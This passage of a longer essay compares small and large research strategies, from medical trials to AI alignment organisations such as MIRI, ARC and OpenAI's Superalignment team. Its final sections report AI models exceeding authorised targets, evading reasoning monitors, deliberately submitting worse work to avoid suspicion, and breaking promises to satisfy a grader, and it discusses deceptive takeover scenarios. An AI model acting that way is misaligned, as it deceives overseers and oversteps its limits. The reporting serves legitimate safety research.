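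The larger a drug's effect, the smaller the trial needed to detect it. Among patients on ventilators, dexamethasone cut deaths from 41.4% to 29.3%, and a trial with about 240 such patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Among patients who needed no extra oxygen, the drug did not help and may have done harm. A small trial could therefore have succeeded if its designers had known in advance to enroll only patients on ventilators.

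RECOVERY was also a set of many trials. It began with four drugs and added others over time, and researchers stopped testing a treatment once it was clear whether it worked. Hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir, azithromycin and blood plasma from recovered patients did not reduce deaths. Dexamethasone and three later treatments reduced deaths, at least for some patients. Sharing one control group also reduced the number of patients needed. Testing four drugs in separate trials with 2,000 patients per group would take 16,000 people, but only 10,000 if all four shared a control group.

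### Harm from trials that are too small

An uninformative trial does more damage in medicine than in website testing, because doctors have to treat patients while they wait for an answer. In March 2020, a non-randomised French study of 36 patients seemed to show that hydroxychloroquine cleared the coronavirus. American regulators authorised emergency use that month and withdrew the authorisation in June, when better evidence was available. In the meantime, many patients received the drug, and a large share of the world's COVID-19 trials tested it instead of other treatments.

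By August 2020, doctors in the United States had given plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients to more than 70,000 people under a special access programme with no control group. That was several times as many people as the RECOVERY trial needed to show a few months later that plasma did not lower the death rate. If the programme had assigned treatment at random, it could have settled the question that summer.

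When trials are small, researchers can also miss a treatment that works. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in patients with heart attacks. Most were too small to be conclusive on their own. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues combined the results in the order the trials were completed. They found that the first eight trials, with 2,432 patients, were together enough to show by 1973 that the drug saved lives. Streptokinase became standard treatment only after two very large trials in the late 1980s. The 25 later trials enrolled more than 34,000 patients, about half of whom did not get the drug.

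The streptokinase trials could be pooled because all of them recorded deaths. Meir Stampfer and colleagues pooled several in 1982 and found a benefit, nine years after the evidence had become strong enough to show it. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization arranged a pooled analysis much sooner. It combined seven steroid trials with 1,703 critically ill patients and confirmed the steroids' benefit within months of RECOVERY's announcement. RECOVERY alone supplied more than half of the statistical weight.

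### When a large plan was necessary

Four features of the trials explain the differences between these cases better than budget size does. BASF and the Manhattan Project both ran many trials on large budgets.

| Case | Cost of one trial | Feedback | Could parts be tested alone? | Did results add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers | Very low for a model wing | Fast and measurable | Yes | Yes, as data for designing wings |
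| MacCready | Low, because repairs were easy | Immediate | Partly | Yes, as changes to one aircraft |
| BASF catalyst | Low compared with a plant | Slow for each test, but 24 ran at once | Yes | Yes, as knowledge about mixtures |
| Manhattan Project | From very low (a sample) to very high (a plant) | Often clear, but late for the plants | Yes, except for the final yield | Yes, once the uranium plants fed each other |
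| LIGO | Very high | No detection for years | Yes, but parts could not detect a wave | Only with enough sensitivity |
| Genome-wide studies | High | Little until samples were large | Yes, as separate groups of patients | Yes, if groups used compatible methods |
| RECOVERY | Moderate for each treatment | About three months | Yes, one treatment at a time | Yes, within one design |

Small trials did best when each was cheap, gave a clear result soon, and tested one part of the problem. Langley's models were cheap and soon gave clear results, but unlike the Wrights' gliders, they could not test how a pilot would control the aircraft or whether the larger frame would hold.

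LIGO, genome-wide studies and RECOVERY needed a large plan because the effect was too small for a small trial to detect. The Manhattan Project needed one because a bomb required kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, more than any laboratory could make. In all four cases, many small trials without a common design would have produced failures or a mixture of true and false successes.

A problem may require a large plan even when that plan is unlikely to work. LIGO's backers had the evidence from the shrinking orbit, and geneticists knew from twin studies that genes affect the risk of depression and schizophrenia, so both groups were committing money to a large search for something that probably existed. The RECOVERY team could not be as confident about any particular drug, but a well-run trial would produce a useful result even if every drug failed. A laboratory that spends five years on one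 untested idea usually has neither advantage, and it may also run over budget, as most of the projects in Flyvbjerg's data did.

Researchers can often estimate the smallest useful trial before they choose a strategy. The geneticists could have done this calculation for candidate genes in the 1990s, although they would have had to guess that the effects were so small. If the laboratory with twenty ideas found that a good idea would take at least two years to show any sign of success, its five-year budget would cover only two trials long enough to be useful.

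## Case histories of AI safety organisations that changed direction

The geneticists and the RECOVERY team could work out how large a trial they needed because they knew what a success would look like. Alignment researchers usually don't, because they want methods that will still work on AI systems far more capable than today's, and nobody can test this yet. So when an organisation drops an alignment project, it is often unclear whether the idea was mistaken, the team carried out a sound idea badly, or the work was too slow to finish before dangerous systems arrive. Other researchers have reason to avoid the idea only if it was mistaken.

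### MIRI's mathematical agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has changed direction several times and published its reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was completely wrong. The table follows MIRI's account of its history.

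| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities interested in extinction risks and better reasoning |
| 2013–2016 | Mathematical foundations of alignment |
| 2017–2020 | New alignment research that relied more on engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Searching for a better plan |
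| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

Most of these phases lasted three years or more, so MIRI made a series of commitments rather than many small trials.

In 2014 MIRI published a research agenda called Agent Foundations. Mathematical models of decision-making usually treat the decision-maker as separate from the world, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and much smaller than that world. It must also reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI's mathematicians looked for exact descriptions of such systems.

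Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called the aim of its research agenda "deconfusion" in *2018 Update* (2018), meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Its researchers did not expect the work to produce a design for safe AI. The agenda led to logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It also led to new theories of rational decision and early descriptions of problems such as how to build an AI system that accepts correction.

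Soares described logical induction as an interesting hint about how AI systems might reason, not a full answer. These results were early successes, like the promising medical discoveries that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed. But nobody knew how often this kind of mathematics leads to safer AI.

### The unpublished directions of 2017

MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions alongside its mathematical work. The most ambitious was a search for a new foundation for AI that people could understand from the start. This foundation would replace gradient descent, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to reduce its errors. MIRI also wanted to find out which parts of thinking a machine could carry out transparently, and to run computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tested that way.

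MIRI's project combined a long commitment with fast trials. Engineers wrote software to test the researchers' intuitions, and tools to repeat the process quickly. Fast trials help only if their results are clear, but Soares conceded that people had to judge the progress mostly by abstract arguments, with weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI also kept the details private by default, partly for fear that publishing them would speed up dangerous AI, so outsiders could not check the work.

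In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it would lead to ways of attacking the whole list of basic alignment problems. But hiring was behind schedule. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, and had gained two by then.

A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, about two years after the optimistic forecast, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work.

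A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the project's failure. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, its highest annual total from 2019 to 2024, and received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy alone. The spending also covered MIRI's other research and moving staff during the pandemic, so only part of it went to the failed project.

### Three explanations for one failure

Soares was uncertain whether the project had failed because his team carried it out badly, because the subject was difficult, or because the theory was flawed. Wu's solver has to consider only the last two, because it never makes mistakes in carrying out the work. A real team has to consider all three. It should drop a flawed theory, but a badly executed project may need different people or methods, and a hard problem may just need more time.

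Some MIRI staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 research, and others moved to new experiments. For the longer term, its leaders considered whether MIRI should host a variety of approaches, commit to one new approach after a period of exploration, or use insights from the 2017 research in a new plan.

Soares still had some hope for the theory. He left it partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought very powerful AI might arrive. Such a deadline can justify abandoning an idea that is still quite likely to be right. Suppose an idea starts with a 50% chance of being valid, and valid ideas of its kind take ten years on average to succeed. After three years without success, the chance that it is valid is still 43%. But if the researchers have only five years left, the chance that it will succeed in time is about 17%. A new idea that also starts with a 50% chance of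 being valid, but would take five years on average if valid, has about a 32% chance.

The researchers should therefore switch, even though the three years of failure were weak evidence against the old idea. Another group that saw only the switch might wrongly conclude that the idea had been refuted. MIRI published so little about the 2017 research that outsiders have almost no evidence for choosing among Soares's three explanations, and another group could repeat the same mistakes.

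### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan, and its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, a change it had begun in 2023. Its new main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's leaders gave two reasons for turning to policy work. The first was that they had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because new models such as GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, was nine years away. The second reason was that officials and the public had responded to warnings about AI better than MIRI had expected. The announcement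 called the policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed.

One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. They thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that technical work on safety standards would influence governments and AI companies more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. They praised the team's work and did not call the mathematics wrong. A reader objected that if MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, it should support the research that would use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders had too little hope in this agenda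 to keep funding it, although the employee was glad it existed.

Later in 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This is mainly a judgement about time, but it is also a forecast, so people who expect more time or faster progress can accept MIRI's account of its own research without agreeing that others should stop.

The new strategy soon had visible results. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, and some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Book sales are an intermediate result, as theorems were under the earlier agenda. MIRI (2025) considered it too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, and governments have not agreed to a halt.

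Donors have funded MIRI's change of direction. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a $6 million target, and two donors then gave another $12.9 million. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, slightly more than at the peak of its research programme. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment research, and in 2026 it started a news channel about AI and compiled Chinese statements on international AI governance for policymakers. As with the founders who dropped their start-ups, nobody can observe what the abandoned research would have achieved.

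### ARC's search for counterexamples

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 and used a much faster way to reject ideas. A researcher proposes a method for training AI systems, then looks for a plausible situation in which it would lead to disaster. If they find one, they repair or replace the method and start again. ARC can therefore rule out most methods without building anything.

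Christiano's early work illustrates the cycle. In the simplest method, an AI system predicts what a camera would show if it carried out a plan. People rate the predicted video, and the system learns to choose plans they like. This fails if the system finds a plan that tampers with the camera so that everything looks fine. A better method gives people AI assistants to help them examine the plan, but it fails if the system relies on facts that no assistant can extract, such as what program a distant computer is running.

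A third method accepts predictions only if they come from a model of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined a system that predicts everything by simulating atoms. People could use its model and still not learn whether anyone had tampered with the camera. In this cycle, researchers test the counterexamples as well as the methods. Christiano noticed that this one was impossible, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer itself, but a more realistic version with a less detailed simulation caused the same problem.

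In all three failures, the AI system knows something that its overseers don't. ARC called the task of getting such a system to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that, for every training method ARC had thought of, ARC could describe a case in which the system would give plainly bad answers despite knowing better.

ARC then invited other people to propose methods. In early 2022 it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. It gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Counting each prize as a success gives a success rate of 16%, although no proposal solved the problem.

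The fast cycle tests an idea separately from its execution, because the idea can fail before anyone builds anything. But the standard is extremely strict, because ARC eliminates a method if it fails in one imagined situation, even one that would never arise in practice. ARC acknowledges that it may miss methods that would work on realistic AI systems. This resembles a first round of successive halving that eliminates almost every candidate, including some that would have done well later.

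### Where ARC's work stands in 2026

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes how hard it was to turn the problem of eliciting latent knowledge into experiments on current AI models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to the related problem of explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal calculations. In 2025 it chose the specific and clearly testable goal of estimating a network's average output better than random sampling can. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), this change led to most of ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress that year, which was the fastest its author had seen since 2022.

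Sampling means running a network on random inputs and recording what happens. If the network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. An estimate based on the network's internal structure might reveal the danger without finding any of those inputs.

A researcher at ARC has described a plan with five parts, the last of which is optional.

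| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimate how a network behaves without relying on sampling | Beats sampling for a simple kind of network with random settings |
| Find the structure that training adds, and use it to improve the estimates | No substantial example that ARC fully understands |
| Handle real-world inputs, such as people's requests to a chatbot | Clearer questions, but very little work so far |
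| Define the behaviour to aim for | Very little recent work, and tests are years away |
| Detect good-looking results produced for the wrong reasons | No precise mathematical statement yet, and low priority |

The first part of ARC's plan suits many small trials because each kind of network is a separate problem with a measurable result. ARC can therefore give some of these problems to academics, and it has opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. But the plan needs more than the first part, just as BASF needed a strong reactor as well as a catalyst.

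The second part matters most for safety, because dangerous behaviour would come from what a network learned in training, and a random network has learned nothing. The ARC researcher wrote that good results on simple examples would be a major advance and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag", so ARC has at least a rough idea of what would count as evidence against its approach.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts in 2025 about difficulties with ARC's research. One concern, raised in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* and the discussion below it, is how to ensure that explanations cover a network's secret plans. Such plans might not affect the network's measured performance, but a method that tried to explain every irrelevant detail would be far too slow. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most of the questions,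 though the answers might not be more comforting.

Christiano left ARC in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government and returned to lead it in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically, apply the method to real-world data, and produce good enough estimates from the explanations. If these three steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a 46% chance of success to give 10% overall.

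Christiano thinks that ARC's work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional opportunity compared with the alternatives. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. By comparison, MIRI took more than three years to give up on its 2017 project and could not say why it had failed.

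### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise did not cover later purchases, so the team's share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's total grew tenfold.

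In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger AI model, as people may one day have to do. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor and, with an improved training method, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The results were much weaker when the models predicted which chatbot answers people would prefer. The experiment was a useful first trial but far from a test of the whole plan.

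OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into its planned four years, after both leaders had left. MIRI reported in its newsletter that Leike complained the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received its promised share of computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams.

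On Leike's account, this was a failure of execution, mainly by the sponsor rather than the researchers. The team did not have time to find out whether its idea would work. Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company, to lead similar research, so the approach continued even though the team would be counted as a failure in a tally of organisations.

A large plan can succeed only if its sponsor keeps paying for it, as LIGO's public funder did through decades without a detection. Suppose a four-year plan has a 20% chance of solving a problem if it runs to the end, and the sponsor has a 30% chance of withdrawing each year. The plan then has a 24% chance of lasting all four years and less than a 5% chance of success. Many small trials reduce this risk because some will finish before the funding stops.

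### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, changed direction for a clearer reason. A neural network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and most of the numbers mix several concepts together. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognisable concept, such as a city or a lie. DeepMind invested heavily in the tool and in 2024 released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

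The team then tested whether the tool helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the original numbers directly. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not seen in training. Classifiers that used a small set of features from the sparse autoencoders did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

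In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, though it expected to keep using them for some purposes, such as exploring what a model has learned. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the team's report among DeepMind's work for the year, along with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues set out a new agenda. Under this agenda, researchers start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

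Poor execution explains part of the result. When the team trained sparse autoencoders on chat data, which was closer to the task, about half of the gap disappeared. The rest may come from a weakness in the idea, or later versions may close it. Time was a smaller factor, because the team already had a tool that needed fewer resources and worked better on this task.

That comparison with a simple alternative made the DeepMind team's decision easier than MIRI's. The team only had to judge whether more research on sparse autoencoders was a better use of its time than the alternatives, not whether the autoencoders would ever work well. But a team can't determine the value of a general tool from one task. The geneticists who studied depression would have been wrong to stop after their first large study found nothing, and a team that always favours the method with the best current score will tend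 to drop ideas that need longer to develop.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, chooses ideas for AI alignment research partly because few other people are working on them. It announced this programme in 2023, arguing that researchers had explored only a small part of the plausible approaches. It expects many of the ideas to fail and hopes that a few will be very valuable. Working on neglected ideas helps if the popular approaches share a hidden flaw, but some ideas are neglected because experts have good reasons to doubt them.

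The programme's best-known project, self-other overlap, draws on research into empathy. AE Studio's researchers train a model so that its internal activity is similar when it processes statements about itself and about others, which they hope will make it less likely to deceive people. In 2024 they tested the method on stories in which a model could protect a valuable object by sending a burglar to the wrong room.

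| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

These are large changes, but they come from an early test on a narrow task. They don't show whether self-other overlap would stop a much more capable system from deceiving people if it had a strong reason to do so and could recognise that it was being tested.

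The figures also don't give a success rate for the programme. Calculating one would require a list of every approach AE Studio had seriously considered, including those it dropped after a few weeks. If a company tried twenty neglected ideas and published the best three, the published results could be excellent, but they wouldn't show whether the company had a poor success rate or had dropped seventeen bad ideas quickly, before spending much money on them.

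### What funders and programmes have counted

The AI Alignment Prize ran four rounds between 2017 and 2019. The Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* reports 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, with awards to 6, 5, 2 and 4 people. That is about 17 awards per 100 entries, close to the 16% rate in ARC's contest. But judges can give prizes to the best entries even if none of them solves anything. The last round had four winners from ten entries, which may mean only that entrants faced less competition.

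In 2021 Nuño Sempere came closer to a success rate by reviewing 23 grants made in 2018 and 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

Forty-eight percent of all the grants met or beat expectations, as did 65% of those with enough information to judge. A course or a literature review could meet the expectations for its grant, so these figures don't measure how many grants led to a working alignment method.

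Training programmes can also count what their participants produce. MATS, which trains alignment researchers, lists the papers from its winter 2025 cohort with their citation counts. One paper with 113 citations studies why models trained to write insecure code sometimes start to misbehave in other ways. But a high citation count doesn't show that an approach works, because a paper that proves an approach hopeless can also attract many citations.

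None of these figures measures how often alignment agendas succeed, and the organisations in this section can't be used to estimate that rate either. They are well known, and most published unusually full explanations of their decisions. Small groups that ran out of money and stopped without an announcement are much harder to find.

### What a success rate for alignment agendas would require

A count would have to start with a list of agendas, made before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each agenda, the researchers would record the starting date, the budget, the number of staff, and what they expected to achieve and by when. MIRI once did part of this. In its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting each year's progress in MIRI's research areas. Such predictions make it harder to redefine success afterwards,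 though an outsider should judge the results.

The count would also need several definitions of success, because the final test of an agenda may not come for years. An agenda might first produce a result that another group reproduces, then a method that beats a simple alternative, then one that AI developers use. Even widespread use would not prove that a method works on far more capable systems, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn about those systems from trials on today's.

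Finally, the count would have to record why each agenda ended. Suppose that of 100 agendas, ten produced a method that developers use, 30 ended because the idea failed a fair test, 20 ended because the team lost its money or staff, and 40 are still running. The success rate is 10% of all agendas, but that wrongly treats the 40 unfinished ones as failures. It is 17% of finished agendas and 25% of those that had a fair test. A funder who wants to know how often grants succeed should use the 17% rate, which includes the teams that collapsed, while a researcher who wants to know how often ideas work should use the 25% rate, which excludes them.

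Deciding why an agenda ended would often require judgement, as it did for Soares, so the records should allow for more than one cause and for "unknown". They should also group agendas that depend on the same assumption, such as those that rely on sparse autoencoders.

Even a careful count would give only a rough estimate of the success rate at first, because there have been few agendas. If three out of 30 independent agendas had succeeded, the observed rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 27%.

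## The dispute over trial and error in AI alignment

Alignment researchers have no reliable success rates to compare, so they argue about strategy mainly from history and logic. Some expect progress to come from many partial attempts, most of them wrong. Others think trial and error, the usual method of science, will fail, either because a failure with a sufficiently capable AI system would leave no chance to try again or because the tests that guide the attempts will miss the worst failures.

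### The case for partial attempts

In 2022 Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but still thought the field was making progress. He took the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, mostly in a good direction. Shimura and Taniyama arrived at a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem more than 350 years old.

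Shimi also cited Copernicus's Sun-centred model, which at first predicted the planets' positions less well than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced. He added that computer scientists who study the difficulty of problems have often learned more by asking why a problem is hard than by waiting for a clean solution. He judged alignment research the same way. He disagreed with how ARC had framed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and with every proposed solution, but he valued the work because it pushed other people to solve the problem or explain what was wrong with it.

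Readers raised two good objections. One was that many great ideas looked worthless at first, but many other ideas that looked worthless really were, and historians of science rarely write about those. The other was that a mistake in the history of science counts as productive if it helped to solve any important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve a particular one. Another reader pointed out that the alignment problem might have no solution, and wanted at least a few people to try to prove this. Shimi agreed that this was worth doing.

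Paul Christiano makes a narrower argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must align a system that could take over the world on their first attempt, but he argues that they can learn from experiments before then. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, work towards standards of interpretability that they can't yet meet, and answer open theoretical questions. He also considers MIRI's lack of success weak evidence that alignment is intractable, because society has put so little effort into it.

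Christiano concedes that feedback will be worse than in most fields. An engineer whose bridge falls down has to change the design, but a company can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. Developers may not be forced to solve it until it is too late, and researchers may not be able to tell from experiments which small-scale failures resemble the real danger. He thinks poor feedback makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

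### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky's case against relying on trial and error appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). It has four main premises:

- A misaligned AI system above some level of capability would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the failure.
- Researchers must therefore develop their methods on weaker systems.
- Stronger systems have more options, so some alignment problems appear only in them.
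- Developers can't solve the problem by stopping at weaker systems, because somebody else will soon build a stronger one.

If all four are true, a method has to work the first time anyone uses it on a dangerous system. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists often do.

Yudkowsky and Soares expand the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. In their analogy, you test whether a colleague would abuse power as dictator of your country by making him mock dictator of a town. He knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI system that it has a real chance to seize power, but this would work only on systems that are easy enough to fool.

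Even a very successful theory can fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed tests in many areas, but someone who used it to aim a spacecraft at another star at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight difference between Mercury's predicted and observed orbits.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more work. For a catastrophe to come without warning, every generation would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. He thinks people would see larger and larger failures, though they might explain them away, and would have "many shots" at the problem.

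In the discussion of Barak's post, Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill them. Methods developed where failure is survivable must still work where it is fatal. One commenter accepted this but noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions need not matter. The disagreement is therefore about whether the ability to take over would change how a system behaves. Another commenter thought it obviously would, since a system with hidden aims has much more reason to act on them once it can succeed.

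Barak doubts that one model would wait so that a later one could take over. But a commenter described a serious problem that would arise if AI systems with hidden aims cooperated and those above a certain level of capability could avoid detection. Researchers could then study only the weaker systems, and their methods would have to work on much stronger ones that they had never caught.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) suggests building up to vastly smarter AI in small steps. Developers would first build an AI system they could trust with research tasks that take a human expert a year. That system would help to build one that could be trusted with two-year tasks, and so on, so no system would have to align a vastly smarter one. A commenter objected that this assumes the hardest part, an overseer who can tell whether a successor is honest. In an early experiment,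 a simulated hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the human judges couldn't tell that it wasn't.

Each small step also has to be very safe. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all of them do is 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. The plan is much more likely to work if the overseers can notice a bad step and redo it.

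### Failures that tests do not reveal

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, begins *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) with the usual method of engineering, which is to try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He then describes several ways people can miss what has gone wrong, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

| Reason for missing the problem | Wentworth's example |
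|---|---|
| People have an incentive to hide it | A company pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a manager's screen, so they write software that fails silently |
| Nobody asks the right question | An AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works well, and nobody asks whether it could become a bomb |
| Nobody can judge the answer | A medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder can't tell whether a warning about it is true |
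| The harm takes too long to appear | Leaded petrol made engines run smoothly, but its effects on health took decades to show |
| The measure differs from the goal | Reported crime falls while actual crime does not |

Wentworth is especially critical of a common training method in which people rate an AI system's answers and developers train it to get higher ratings. This corrects the mistakes that raters notice but rewards the ones they consistently overlook, so the remaining faults are harder to see. This can happen even if the system isn't very capable and has no intention to deceive.

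Wentworth concludes from this that researchers should mostly prepare for situations in which trial and error fails, because people will probably survive the others anyway. This conclusion also depends on how much research can achieve in each case. Suppose trial and error is equally likely to work or fail, and an extra research programme would raise the chance of survival from 90% to 92% if trial and error works and from 5% to 6% if it fails. The programme would then do more good in the easier case. Christiano thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier cases, although his research concentrates on hard ones.

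Feedback can also be partly useful, and researchers can sometimes improve it. For example, ARC found a way to test training methods against imagined counterexamples before anyone could test them on a dangerous system.

Of the hidden failures, deception worries both sides most. Yudkowsky argues that once AI systems can deliberately appear aligned, researchers may never observe the problems that arise later. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that solving it would let them observe the later problems and work on them. If they fail to solve it, he argues, people will already have lost, so the later problems won't matter. His reply is sound but incomplete, because a method that exposes deception in weaker systems might fail in stronger ones.

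### Whether recent failures appeared in time

Some failures in 2026 followed the pattern that Barak expects. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after building the test, did so 0% of the time.

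Other results make the improvement harder to interpret, because some of the tools for checking the new model became less reliable. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol had. Apollo Research considered the results of its own independent tests of Astra less informative for this reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledged that the model could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, though mostly when researchers told it to. It also reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

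Developers have caught other failures by looking beyond a model's final answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs in about 5% of sampled episodes that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

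Such cases show that people can discover some hidden failures before those failures do great harm. The cases can't show what share of hidden failures people discover, because the ones nobody noticed are missing from the list, which is another form of survivorship bias.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI also ran an experiment on a failure that ordinary tests would miss. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell which aim a model had, the researchers had to make it believe that the grader's criteria differed from what the developers wanted.

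Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although finishing its coding task meant breaking that promise.

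| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version's honesty depended heavily on the grader's supposed preferences, but a tester who saw only the 9% result would think it fairly honest. The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave the models a reason to falsify official reports. In 14 coding tests, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on trivial matters, such as the type of quotation mark.

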